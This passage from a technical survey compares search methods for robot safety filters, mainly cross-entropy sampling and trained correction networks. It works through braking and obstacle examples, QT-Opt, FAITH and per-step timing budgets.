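Their safe set comes from a known model of the dynamics, so the method doesn't search a safety critic. They tested it in a simulation of a quadrotor avoiding spherical obstacles, where it followed the reference path more closely than the unweighted filter and took a similar time per step. The constraints in the simulation included slack, which allows small violations.

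With a learned safety critic, the weighting would change which accepted action the filter chooses, but it wouldn't make the accepted set easier to search. For the obstacle straight ahead, the set still has two pieces, so the filter still has to search both.

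## Cross-entropy search and other repeated sampling

When a controller draws a single batch of candidates, it finds out which parts of the action space score well and then stops. The cross-entropy method uses the scores to draw the next batch in a better place. According to *GACEM* (2020), a paper on finding many solutions to the same constraint, Rubinstein developed the method in 1997 to estimate the probability of rare events and extended it to optimization in 2002. For a safety critic, it works as follows:

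1. Draw $N$ candidates from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and clip them to the action limits.
2. Score each candidate with the critic.
3. Keep the $k$ best, called the elites.
4. Set $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the mean and standard deviation of the elites.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until $\mu$ and $\sigma$ barely change.

If the action has several coordinates, each usually gets its own mean and standard deviation. The method needs the critic's scores but not its gradients, and in its basic form it uses only the ranking of the scores.

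### Two rounds on the braking example

Start with a Gaussian centered on the proposal to coast, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Draw eight candidates per round and keep the three with the highest scores. Suppose the draws come out like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | mean 0, s.d. 0.5 | mean −0.46, s.d. 0.19 |
| Candidates | −0.71, −0.42, −0.25, −0.08, 0.06, 0.19, 0.38, 0.66 | −0.78, −0.65, −0.57, −0.49, −0.44, −0.36, −0.28, −0.15 |
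| Elites | −0.71, −0.42, −0.25 | −0.78, −0.65, −0.57 |
| Refitted Gaussian | mean −0.46, s.d. 0.19 | mean −0.67, s.d. 0.09 |

After the first round, the mean of −0.46 scores −0.001 and just fails the threshold of zero, although the best candidate, −0.71, passes. Two of the three elites fail the threshold and pull the mean back towards coasting. After the second round, the mean scores 0.018 and passes.

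More rounds would move the mean further towards full braking, but the standard deviation shrinks each time, which limits how far the search can go. If the controller keeps the best three eighths of a very large batch, and the score rises steadily in one direction, each round moves the mean by 1.01 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to 55% of its previous value. The mean can therefore move at most 2.2 initial standard deviations, however many rounds there are. An initial standard deviation of 0.5 is wide enough to reach full braking. With the narrow coasting policy from earlier, whose standard deviation is 0.2, the mean stalls at about −0.45 and the mass hits the wall.

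A common refinement is smoothing, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Decentralized Cross-Entropy Method*, write as

$$\phi^{l+1} = \alpha\,\phi' + (1-\alpha)\,\phi^{l}.$$

Here $\phi'$ contains the newly fitted parameters, $\phi^l$ the old ones, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Smoothing protects against an unlucky batch, but it doesn't fix the stall. If the same $\alpha$ applies to the mean and the standard deviation, each round moves the mean less and shrinks the standard deviation less, and the mean still moves 2.2 standard deviations in total. Starting with a wider distribution or setting a minimum standard deviation fixes the stall.

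### QT-Opt

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known use of this search on a Q-function. It describes a system that learned to grasp objects from camera images. At each step, the controller scores 64 candidate gripper commands and fits a Gaussian to the best 6, then repeats this once with new samples from that Gaussian, for a total of 128 critic evaluations. Training uses the same search to find the best next action when computing the Q-function's targets. After more than 580,000 grasp attempts on seven robots, the system grasped objects it had never seen with a 96% success rate.

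Kalashnikov and colleagues chose the search over the alternatives in the previous section because a second network that outputs the best action often makes training unstable, and a critic with a single peak fits grasping badly. Reaching towards either of two objects can score high while reaching into the gap between them scores low.

QT-Opt's critic estimates task value, not safety. The reward is 1 for lifting an object and −0.05 for each step before the end. If the search misses the best command, the robot usually only misses a grasp, and QT-Opt learned to regrasp. If a safety filter's search makes a similar error, the robot may not be able to try again. The later *Quantile QT-Opt* (2019) kept the search but learned a distribution of values for each action, which lets the robot take risk into account, though the task was still grasping.

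Using the same search in training and at run time should also help with safety. A reachability critic trained this way would rate a state by the best action the search finds there, so a state would get a bad score if the search kept missing its only safe action.

The number of elites matters more as the action gains dimensions. QT-Opt's action has eight numbers, three of them yes/no commands, and Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the method as moderately robust to local optima on low-dimensional problems. Suppose only one direction in the action space affects safety. The best 6 of 64 candidates then lie on average 1.74 standard deviations along that direction. In every other direction the elites are random, and their mean is off by about 0.41 standard deviations. These errors combine to about 1 standard deviation of movement that doesn't affect safety for a seven-joint arm, and nearly 2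 for a 24-joint hand, which is more than the useful movement.

### Adding a constraint

The search above follows the safest-action rule, so it overcorrects. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by changing how the algorithm picks the elites. Applied to a single action and a critic, their rule is:

- If at least $k$ candidates pass the threshold, rank only those by closeness to the proposal, or by task value, and keep the best $k$.
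- If fewer than $k$ pass, rank all candidates by safety score and keep the best $k$.

On the draws in the table, only −0.71 passes in the first round, so the elites are the same as before. In the second round four candidates pass. The three nearest to coasting are −0.49, −0.57 and −0.65, so the mean is −0.57 instead of −0.67. The nearest, −0.49, is 0.016 away from the smallest safe correction.

Wen and Topcu themselves sample the parameters of whole policies and evaluate each policy by running it. They tested the method on a simulated robot that must reach a goal region, with four combinations of objective and constraint and five runs of each. In all the experiments, it found policies that satisfied the constraint, even when the starting policy violated it. Constrained policy optimization, a gradient-based method, needed far more samples or settled on policies that violated the constraint.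 Wen and Topcu also prove a form of convergence, but note that the method can end in a local optimum.

Their rule assumes the constraint values are correct, as *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) points out. That paper's planner sets its threshold at each step from the estimated costs of following the current policy. With a critic, this would work much like comparing a candidate's score with the state's value.

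A simpler option is to subtract a penalty and run the ordinary method on

$$-\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 - c\,[\varepsilon - Q(s,a)]^+,$$

where the last bracket is the shortfall from the threshold, or zero if the action passes. The weight $c$ is hard to choose. In the braking example with $c=5$ and a threshold of zero, the best action is −0.244, so even a perfect search ends in a collision. The weight has to be at least about 10 for the best action to be safe, and a critic ten times flatter would need a weight ten times larger.

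Even with a penalty, unsafe candidates can also pull the mean towards them. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) considers a system close to danger, where few candidates are safe and unsafe ones still fill most of the elite places. Its method discards the unsafe candidates before fitting, and it violated constraints less than the penalty version did with the same learned model. However, this can leave too few elites. In round 1 of the braking example, only −0.71 remains, so the fitted standard deviation is zero and every later draw is the same action.

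Giving every failing candidate the same large penalty causes a different problem, because the filter then ranks those candidates against each other by closeness to the proposal. In round 1 the elites would be −0.71, 0.06 and −0.08, and their mean of −0.243 would be further from safety than with Wen and Topcu's ranking. *LS3* (2021), a planner for robots that work from camera images, puts a large negative reward on plans that break a constraint. When it finds no valid plan, it loosens its safe-set threshold by 20% and restarts the search. A safety filter could reasonably do this only if the original threshold had a margin to spare.

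With several safety critics, the search must combine their values to rank candidates that violate constraints. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks them by the number of violated constraints, then by total violation, then by reward. An action that badly violates one constraint therefore ranks above one that slightly violates two, which is wrong if the bad violation is a collision.

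The rounds can also be spread across policy updates during training instead of all running within one control step. *SGPC* (2026) runs a small local search around the policy network's output and uses a cost critic to pick a nearby action with a lower predicted violation. Training then pulls the policy's output towards this action, so the policy moves towards the accepted set over many updates.

### Exponentially weighted averaging

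Path-integral methods, another family of sampling methods from control engineering, keep every candidate and weight it by its score. They normally average whole action sequences that a model has simulated. For a single action and a reachability critic, the rule becomes

$$\bar a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(Q(s,a_j)/\lambda)}.$$

The controller can execute $\bar a$ or center the next batch on it. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favors high scores. With the eight candidates from round 1 of the braking example:

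| Temperature $\lambda$ | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | −0.71 | −0.58 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Passes a threshold of zero | yes | yes | no | no |

A low temperature $\lambda$ gives nearly the best candidate, and a high one gives nearly the plain average. The right temperature depends on the scale of the critic's scores. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the elites in the cross-entropy method, but here it has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by 10. This makes it hard to choose one temperature for a safety critic, whose scores may differ a lot between actions in one state and hardly at all in another.

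The formula also leaves out the threshold, so a candidate that just passes gets almost the same weight as one that just fails. A filter can apply the threshold by giving failing candidates zero weight and weighting the rest by their closeness to the proposal.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) uses the same exponentials in its training target, which contains $\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}[\exp(Q/\lambda)]$ over actions drawn near those of a known policy. This term lies between the average and the highest value of those actions. Because it averages the actions' values and not the actions themselves, it avoids the problem in the next example.

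### Averaging across an obstacle

For the obstacle straight ahead, with $Q(a)=a^2-0.16$, steering is safe when $|a| \ge 0.4$. Suppose eight candidates drawn around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 are −0.74, −0.52, −0.33, −0.11, 0.08, 0.29, 0.58 and 0.81. The four with the highest scores are 0.81, −0.74, 0.58 and −0.52. All four are safe, but their mean is 0.03, which would steer the car almost straight into the obstacle.

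The refitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.67, wider than the initial one. A single Gaussian cannot cover both safe regions without also covering the obstacle between them. *GACEM* makes the same criticism of the standard cross-entropy method for constraint satisfaction in general.

Ranking the passing candidates by closeness to the proposal doesn't help. If the proposal is to drive straight, the elites lie just beyond 0.4 on both sides, and each is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Six elites all fall on the same side only 3% of the time, and a five-to-one split at about 0.45 gives a mean of 0.30, which still hits the obstacle. Further rounds usually break the tie, because more of the next draws fall on the side with more elites. But a controller that runs only two rounds, as QT-Opt does, may stop before that happens.

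Weighted averaging has the same weakness. With the eight candidates above and $\lambda=0.2$, the average is 0.20 and fails. With $\lambda=0.05$, it is 0.65 and passes, because 0.81 scores clearly better than −0.74. If the left candidate had been −0.80 instead of −0.74, the two sides would score nearly the same, and the average would be about 0.13 even with $\lambda=0.05$.

*MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes the same effect in predicted futures, where averaging a path that goes left with one that goes right can put the predicted position near the obstacle, even though neither path goes there.

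### Repairs

The simplest fix is to execute a candidate instead of the mean. The critic has already scored every candidate, so this needs no further evaluation, whereas the mean is a new action that it has not scored. In the obstacle example, the controller could take −0.52, the passing candidate closest to driving straight. Yet Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that the output is typically the mean. Among recent planners, *VPFlow* (2026) tests both options, using one variant of the cross-entropy method that executes the final mean and another that draws one elite at random with weights like those above. According to the paper, refitting can also lose good candidates between rounds. Its own search keeps individual elites and mutates them, so the best score never falls. A cross-entropy search has the same guarantee if it stores the best candidate from all rounds.

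A mixture of several Gaussians could cover both sides of an obstacle, but most of its components can end up in the same place. Zhang, Jin and colleagues showed this on a function of one variable with eight local optima, tuning each method and running it ten times at each sample size. The single Gaussian moved to a local optimum even when some of its samples were near the global one. The mixture ranked all its samples together, so most of its components moved to the same local optimum, and it found the global one consistently only with 1,000 samples. Their own method, which splits the samples and elites among several independent searches and returns the best result, found the global optimum consistently at every sample size they tried.

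Splitting a small number of candidates among several searches can leave too few elites in each. Four searches that shared QT-Opt's 64 candidates and 6 elites would each have 16 candidates and one or two elites, and a single elite has no spread to fit. Averaging the results of the separate searches at the end can also produce an unsafe action. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bregman Centroid Guided Cross-Entropy Method*, use a weighted average of several searches to guide the next round, but warn that it "is not guaranteed to avoid obstacles". Their controller instead executes the first action of the best search.

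The search can also collapse onto one side in a single round. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) proves that this happens whenever one group of samples is larger than the elite set and every sample in it scores better than every sample outside it. The paper changes the algorithm to keep the worse-scoring options, because they may become the better ones later. For a filter that corrects one action, collapsing onto a safe side is harmless, and even useful if the controller then stays on that side. *LS3* draws part of its first batch from the distribution it ended with at the previous step, and a filter that did the same would be less likely to flip between left and right.

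Collapse onto a false peak is dangerous. In the two-post example, only actions beyond about 0.35 on either side score higher than the false peak at 0. If the search starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that at least one of 64 draws gets that far is 3%. *LS3* draws a share of its candidates uniformly from the whole action space to reduce this risk. If 8 of the 64 are drawn uniformly, about five would score higher than the false peak, but they would probably lie on both sides, so the mean could still be unsafe.

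The controller should therefore always score the final action again. If the mean fails, the controller can execute the best passing candidate from any round, or the safety actor's action if no candidate passed. This takes one or two more critic evaluations and catches every failure in this section except those where the critic is wrong.

### Comparisons at an equal number of critic calls

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare one-shot sampling, cross-entropy search and gradient steps on the same safety critic with the same number of critic calls. No published filter seems to run cross-entropy search over a single action on a safety critic. Recent filters draw one batch of candidate actions, as Tabbara and colleagues do. The robot arm filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* scores 7,600 candidates in one batch. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with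 Learned Safety Filters* (2026) samples only between the proposed action and a fallback action, like the filter for racing drivers.

In *Safe Score Matching*, increasing the batch from 8 to 32 candidates on a reachability critic removed all the violations seen in testing, but the system tracked its target less closely. The comparison changed only the batch size, not the kind of search.

Work on task critics and planners mixes sampling and gradient steps more freely. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) draws 32 candidates from a policy, improves each with two gradient steps, and executes the highest-scoring one under the most pessimistic of four critics. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both best-of-$N$ sampling and repeated gradient steps on a task critic as baselines. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) adds gradient steps to the cross-entropy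 method in a planner that simulates action sequences. On a simulated humanoid and dog, the refined candidates helped most when the planner used them both to refit the Gaussian and to choose the final plan. However, the budgets were unequal, with 256 sequences for the plain method and 192 for the refined one.

The examples here suggest that the best search method depends on the critic's shape. When the score rises steadily in one direction, the best of 128 draws is on average about 2.6 standard deviations out in that direction. Two rounds of 64 draws with six elites reach about 2.5, so refitting doesn't help. Gradient steps work well on the braking example, but uniform draws do better on the two-post example. Refitting should help most when an action passes only if several coordinates are right at once, because one batch rarely contains such an action, but later rounds can narrow the search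 in all the coordinates together.

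## Search time at each control step, and networks trained to replace the search

All of these searches have to finish before the machine needs its next command. A controller that runs at 20 Hz, the rate in Tabbara and colleagues' robot-arm simulations, has 50 ms for each control step. At 50 Hz, the rate of the humanoid in FAITH, it has 20 ms. Within that time it has to read the sensors, turn the readings into the critic's input, get a proposed action, score it and, if it fails, find another. The total is roughly

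$$T = T_{\text{encode}} + T_{\text{task}} + n\,T_{\text{critic}},$$

where $n$ is the number of critic calls that run one after another. The controller encodes the observation only once per step, because all the candidates in a search share the same state and differ only in the action.

A search that overruns can make a recoverable state irrecoverable. In the braking example, full braking from position 0.5 stops the mass 0.049 short of the wall. If the mass coasts for 51 ms from there while the controller searches, even full braking can't prevent the collision.

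The parts of a system can run at different rates. FAITH's humanoid scans its surroundings with a laser ten times a second, and its controller reuses the latest scan until the next one arrives. A separate 1,000 Hz loop drives the joints towards the commanded positions. The controller therefore doesn't have to wait for a new scan before issuing a command, but the scan it uses may be 100 ms old, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 15 cm in that time. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much such delays matter.

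### Where 220 milliseconds go

Tabbara and colleagues timed their camera-based filter over 100 steps, feeding the networks one input at a time. The filter's encoder, the image-and-language part of a large pretrained robot model, condenses the camera images, the safety sentence and the arm's position into 2,048 numbers.

| Time in ms | Safe Grab | Safe Wipe | Stack Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.8 |
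| One critic call | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| One safety actor call | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Whole filter, safety actor's action | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| Whole filter, search for the nearest safe action | 219.4 | 225.6 | 221.7 |

Executing the safety actor's action just fits into the available 50 ms, but the search takes more than 200 ms. This didn't affect the results in simulation, because the simulator paused until the filter finished. A real arm would keep moving on an old command for several control steps.

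The search only has to run when a proposal fails the critic's check, which happened on 13% of steps in Safe Wipe and 69% of steps with four blocks. The average step in Safe Wipe would then take about 66 ms, but this average is misleading because the controller misses its deadline on exactly the steps where the critic rates the proposal as dangerous.

Scoring the candidates one by one could explain most, but not all, of the time the search added, which was between 176 and 182 ms. The timed search used 200 candidates, half of them noisy copies of the proposal and half draws from the safety actor. Making the 200 critic calls and 100 actor calls in turn, the slowest way to call the networks, would take about 129 ms, which leaves about 50 ms unexplained. Tabbara and colleagues mention a "sampling loop" but don't state whether they scored the candidates in batches.

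A loop over single candidates is still the most likely explanation. A critic of this size needs roughly two million multiplications per action, so 200 actions need about 400 million. The data-centre GPU in these experiments can do tens of trillions per second. Nearly all of the 0.44 ms for a single call must therefore be fixed startup time, which a batch incurs only once. The safety actor also outputs the mean and spread of its distribution together, so 100 draws from it require only one call.

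No one seems to have published how many milliseconds it takes to score a batch of actions with a safety critic. The closest evidence is from FAITH, where a search over 1,025 sampled actions was 18 times slower than a trained filter network. If a critic call and a filter call take about the same time, scoring the actions one at a time would have been about a thousand times slower. So Zhang and colleagues presumably scored them in batches, and a large batch still took noticeably longer than a single pass.

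### Calls in parallel and calls in turn

After the encoder and the task controller run, the arm has about 7 ms left in each step, enough for 16 critic calls one after another. The following table estimates how long the searches from the earlier sections take at 0.44 ms per call. It counts a gradient step as two calls because it needs both a forward and a backward pass. The last column assumes that a batch takes as long as one call, so the true times are somewhat longer.

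| Search | Actions scored | Rounds that must run in turn | Everything in turn | Batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 candidates at once | 200 | 1 | 88 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Cross-entropy search, 2 rounds of 64 | 128 | 2 | 56 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 5 gradient steps | 5 | 5 | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| 20 gradient steps | 20 | 20 | 18 ms | 18 ms |
| 20 gradient steps from 38 starts | 760 | 20 | 669 ms | 18 ms |

A batch of 200 candidates would fit into the remaining time even if it took ten times as long as a single call. Gradient steps can't be batched this way, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. A GPU can therefore handle more starting points in almost the same time, but each extra step adds to the total. On a small onboard processor with little parallel capacity, the times are closer to those in the "everything in turn" column, and sampling loses its speed advantage.

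Tabbara and colleagues propose drawing fewer candidates, which gives a coarser approximation of the nearest safe action, or executing the safety actor's action directly. They also suggest training a network to output the nearest safe action, but leave this to future work. They don't mention scoring the candidates in one batch, which would be the easiest thing to try.

### A network that outputs the corrected action

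FAITH trains such a network. It reads the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction $\Delta_\omega$, where $\omega$ stands for the network's weights. The controller executes

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \text{clip}\big(a_{\text{prop}} + \Delta_\omega(s, a_{\text{prop}})\big).$$

Written for a reachability critic where higher is safer, the training loss is the average over many states and proposals of

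$$\|a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda\,[\varepsilon - Q(s,a_{\text{exec}})]^+.$$

The distance term in the loss keeps the correction small. The penalty term is the action's shortfall from the threshold, or zero if the action passes. Training backpropagates the loss through the fixed critic to update the filter's weights. The gradient search in an earlier section works similarly, but it improves a single action rather than a network that will handle many states.

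Zhang and colleagues start with a filter that barely changes the proposed actions and raise $\lambda$ gradually during training. The training states come from recorded transitions. Some proposed actions are recorded and others are random, so the filter also learns to correct actions that the current task policy would never propose.

The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough, for the same reason as in a penalised search, where the braking example needed a weight of at least about 10. In general, the minimum moves onto the edge of the accepted set once

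$$\lambda \ge \frac{2\,\|a^* - a_{\text{prop}}\|}{\|\nabla_a Q(s,a^*)\|},$$

where $a^*$ is the nearest action that passes. Large corrections and flat critics need the largest weights. This gives a cliff, and Zhang and colleagues found one when they varied the final weight on a simple system called the double integrator. With a quarter of their usual weight, 0.01% of runs were safe. With half of it, 99.99% were. Doubling the weight kept every run safe at a slightly lower return. On a simulated car the decline was gentler, with 95.3% of runs safe at a quarter of the weight and 99.5% at half.

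### What the network does when no action passes

If every action fails the threshold, the penalty is active everywhere, and the loss becomes $\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda(\varepsilon - Q(s,a))$. Let $a_\lambda$ be the action with the lowest loss and $a_{\text{safest}}$ the one with the highest safety score. Since $a_\lambda$ has the lowest loss, its loss is at most that of $a_{\text{safest}}$. Rearranging this inequality gives

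$$Q(s,a_{\text{safest}}) - Q(s,a_\lambda) \le \frac{\|a_{\text{safest}}-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 - \|a_\lambda-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2}{\lambda} \le \frac{\text{diam}(\mathcal{A})^2}{\lambda}.$$

The diameter $\text{diam}(\mathcal{A})$ is the largest distance between any two actions. As $\lambda$ grows, the filter's choice approaches the least harmful action, and the controller needs no separate rule for states where no action is safe.

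The bound is loose. At position 0.5 with speed 1.05, the mass can't stop before the wall. The action set has diameter 2, so at $\lambda=20$ the bound allows a shortfall of 0.2, almost the whole difference between the best and worst actions in that state. But if the proposal is to coast, the lowest-loss correction at $\lambda=20$ is already full braking, which has no shortfall. For 29 joint commands that each run from −1 to 1, the squared diameter is 116, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 requires $\lambda=11{,}600$.

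The bound also assumes the network reaches the lowest loss for every input. Training follows the critic's gradient, so it can settle on the same false peaks as a gradient search, such as the one between the two posts.

### Training the task policy through the filter

A filter that corrects one action at a time can leave a robot stuck, as with the arm that jittered in front of an obstacle. FAITH avoids this by training the task policy with the filter in place. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the policy receives the task reward that the corrected action earned. To the policy, the filter is simply part of the world:

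$$\tilde f(s,a_{\text{prop}}) = f\big(s, F(s,a_{\text{prop}})\big), \qquad \tilde r(s,a_{\text{prop}}) = r\big(s, F(s,a_{\text{prop}})\big).$$

Here $f$ is the unknown dynamics, $r$ the reward and $F$ the filter. Treating the proposal as the policy's action also removes the log-probability problem that affects SQRL and CSC, because the learning algorithm can compute the proposal's probability exactly.

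*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter doesn't lower the best long-run return a safe policy can achieve. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. Any policy combined with the filter is safe, so its return can't exceed that of the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter doesn't change its return.

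The theorem holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one, so a filter that always switches to the safety actor gives the same optimum as one that makes the smallest correction. The selection rule still matters for a policy trained without the filter, and for how quickly a policy learns. The theorem assumes that the filter doesn't change over time and that training starts in states from which the system can stay safe.

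A projection sends many different unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*, and it makes learning through a filter harder. In the braking example, every proposal from −0.474 to 1, or 74% of the range, leads to the same acceleration. If the policy proposes accelerations around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, only about one proposal in 18,000 leads to anything else, so the policy gets almost no signal about which way to move. If the projection is instead the last layer of the policy network, the gradient loses its component perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, which has much the same effect.

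The penalties that SQRL and USL add to the policy's objective would supply such a signal, since they grow with the critic's estimate of how unsafe the proposed action is. FAITH omits them because a safety term in the objective can pull the policy away from its task.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car, with five random seeds per method. In one task the car drives to a goal while avoiding four pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a square wall. They compared two filters, each with a learned fallback policy. One filter relies on the learned safety value alone. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car stops safely.

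The simulating filter had no violations in either task throughout training. The value-based filter had some because its network was only approximately right, but it had fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning and constrained policy optimisation. Both filters matched or exceeded the task returns of those two unfiltered methods, and the simulating filter had the highest return in the circling task. However, it needs a simulator at every step, so when the system's dynamics are unknown, a controller can use only the value-based filter, which allows some violations.

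FAITH's ablations measure how much joint training helps. Compared with the full method, training the task policy without the filter and adding the filter afterwards lowered the return on the car from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%. On the double integrator, the return fell from −220.6 to −230.5 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 97.5%. Zhang and colleagues also froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it. The return was nearly as high as with joint training, and 99.98% of runs were safe on the double integrator and 100% on the car. So the filter can work with a policy it wasn't trained with, at least within the same environment.

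### FAITH on three systems

The double integrator is the braking example with a second wall at −1. The reward draws the mass towards points outside the walls, so the task conflicts with safety. Zhang and colleagues trained three seeds per method and evaluated 4,096 starting states, 350 of which were infeasible. FAITH kept the mass safe from every feasible start, with a return within 1% of the analytically optimal controller's. From the infeasible starts, its mean overshoot past the wall was 0.1499, the same as the optimal controller's.

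On Car-Circle, the circling task from a similar benchmark, all runs with FAITH were safe, while every competing method had violations. Zhang and colleagues also used this task to compare the trained filter with a search, keeping the task policy and the critic the same. The search keeps a proposed action if it passes. Otherwise, it samples 1,025 actions and takes the nearest one that passes, or the safest one if none do.

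| | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, trained filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Double integrator, search | −220.65 | 100% |
| Car-Circle, trained filter | 19.20 | 100% |
| Car-Circle, search | 18.84 | 96.88% |

The search did worse than the trained filter on the car. The reported percentages and their spread are consistent with 128 runs for each of the three seeds, which would mean the search failed in 12 of 384 runs and the trained filter in none. That gap is too large to be chance variation between runs, but the comparison covers only three trained critics.

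Coarse sampling is unlikely to explain why the search did worse. The car has only two wheels to control, and 1,025 samples spread evenly over two dimensions lie about 0.06 apart when each command runs from −1 to 1. The comparison also favoured the trained filter, because the task policy had learned with that filter in place and the critic had learned on data from that filter's actions. The search might have done as well if the policy and critic had been trained with it instead, but it would still have been 18 times slower.

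The hardest test uses a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which has to keep all 31 parts of its body out of protected regions that stand for the space people occupy. Falling over doesn't count as unsafe. In one task the robot walks, and in the other it is also pushed at the start. The main competing method treats the robot as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and uses a control barrier function to limit that command. A gain parameter sets how fast the point may approach a region at a given distance, and at gain 0 it may not get any closer.

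| | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Push: safe runs | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return. It failed in two of 4,096 runs (99.95% without failure), compared with 12 for the barrier filter with gain 1, which had practically the same return. This is a modest improvement over a simple method.

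In the push task, the gap of 0.9 percentage points between FAITH and the best barrier filter is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be noise. FAITH's return was about 30% lower. The robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region, as Zhang and colleagues intended. In the runs where every method failed, FAITH's mean penetration into the region was 0.153, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the barrier filters, and penetration varied widely from run to run.

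The trained filter was compared with a search only on two systems, with one and two action dimensions, where searching is easy. It was not compared with a search on the humanoid. The case for replacing the search depends on systems with many joints, where the evidence shows that the trained filter works but not that it beats a well-designed search. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real G1, which kept away from boxes after a light push and fell away from them after a strong one, but they did not measure a failure rate.

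### Other trained replacements

An earlier method, from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022), also trained a second network to edit the proposal. The first policy only maximises task reward, and the editor reads the state and the proposal and outputs an edit $\Delta a$. If actions run from $-A$ to $A$, the executed action is $a_{\text{prop}}+2\Delta a$, clipped to that range. The factor of two lets the editor change any proposal to any action in the range. Most proposals need no correction, so the editor can mostly output values near zero, which makes its task easier to learn.

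The editor's objective differs from FAITH's in its distance term. It measures lost task value instead of distance between actions:

$$d = \max\{0,\ Q_{\text{task}}(s,a_{\text{prop}}) - Q_{\text{task}}(s,a_{\text{exec}})\}.$$

This is the idea behind the highest-task-value rule.

The editor also has no threshold. Its safety critic estimates future constraint costs, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on this critic until the average violation rate meets a target. Yu and colleagues reached rates as low as one violation per 2,000 steps on 12 navigation tasks and two racing tasks. On some tasks, that was up to 200 times lower than for an unconstrained method with similar task performance. But a target for the average rate is a weaker constraint than a threshold on every action. At one violation per 2,000 steps, a robot running at 20 Hz would average one violation every 100 seconds.

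Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the optimisation but run exactly ten iterations of a standard solver at each control step. Their filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, over a short plan of actions, and executes the first action. Reinforcement learning finds the constraints, which normally come from a model of the system, using penalties for violations and for changing the proposed action. Each solver iteration is a matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off at zero, so the filter is a small neural network that needs the same amount of computation at every step.

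The unrolled solver needs between 21,000 and 60,000 arithmetic operations per control step. An ordinary network trained for the same job needs about 86,000, and a model-based filter that solves the problem properly needs 1 to 2.5 million. Yin and colleagues report operation counts but no running times. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, with strong disturbances added to the proposals, the ordinary network violated the limits on 9.6% of steps and the unrolled solver on none. In an undisturbed tracking task where no correction was necessary, the ordinary network changed the proposals by a total of 30.2, compared with 0.0065 for the unrolled solver. The solver leaves safe actions alone almost by construction, which an ordinary network has to learn to do.

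This method uses learned constraints instead of a critic that scores single actions. The constraints are linear, so the set of first actions they allow is always convex, and the filter has the same trouble as a concave critic with an obstacle straight ahead. The method includes a test for whether the filter keeps the system safe forever, but the test requires known linear dynamics and a solver run to convergence. It therefore does not apply to the filter that runs ten iterations on an unknown system.

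A network can also output a constraint, from which a formula computes the corrected action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that divides the action space with a flat boundary, and the controller moves the proposed action to the nearest point on the safe side. The network outputs a vector $u$ with length between 0 and 1. The direction of $u$ points to the safe side, and its length sets how much of the action space the filter rejects. With a single control, the filter accepts a fraction $1-|u|$ of the range, so in the braking example the correct output is $u=-0.737$, which accepts the 26.3% of accelerations that are safe.

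The network never became a reliable filter on the cart-and-pole task without this compact output, when it had to learn the boundary's direction and offset as separate numbers. The full method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established baselines on that task and on a simulated walking robot with six controls. However, Eisele and colleagues train the filter inside a learned model of the dynamics, which has to be accurate wherever the filter operates, so their failure counts don't carry over to a filter trained only from a critic.

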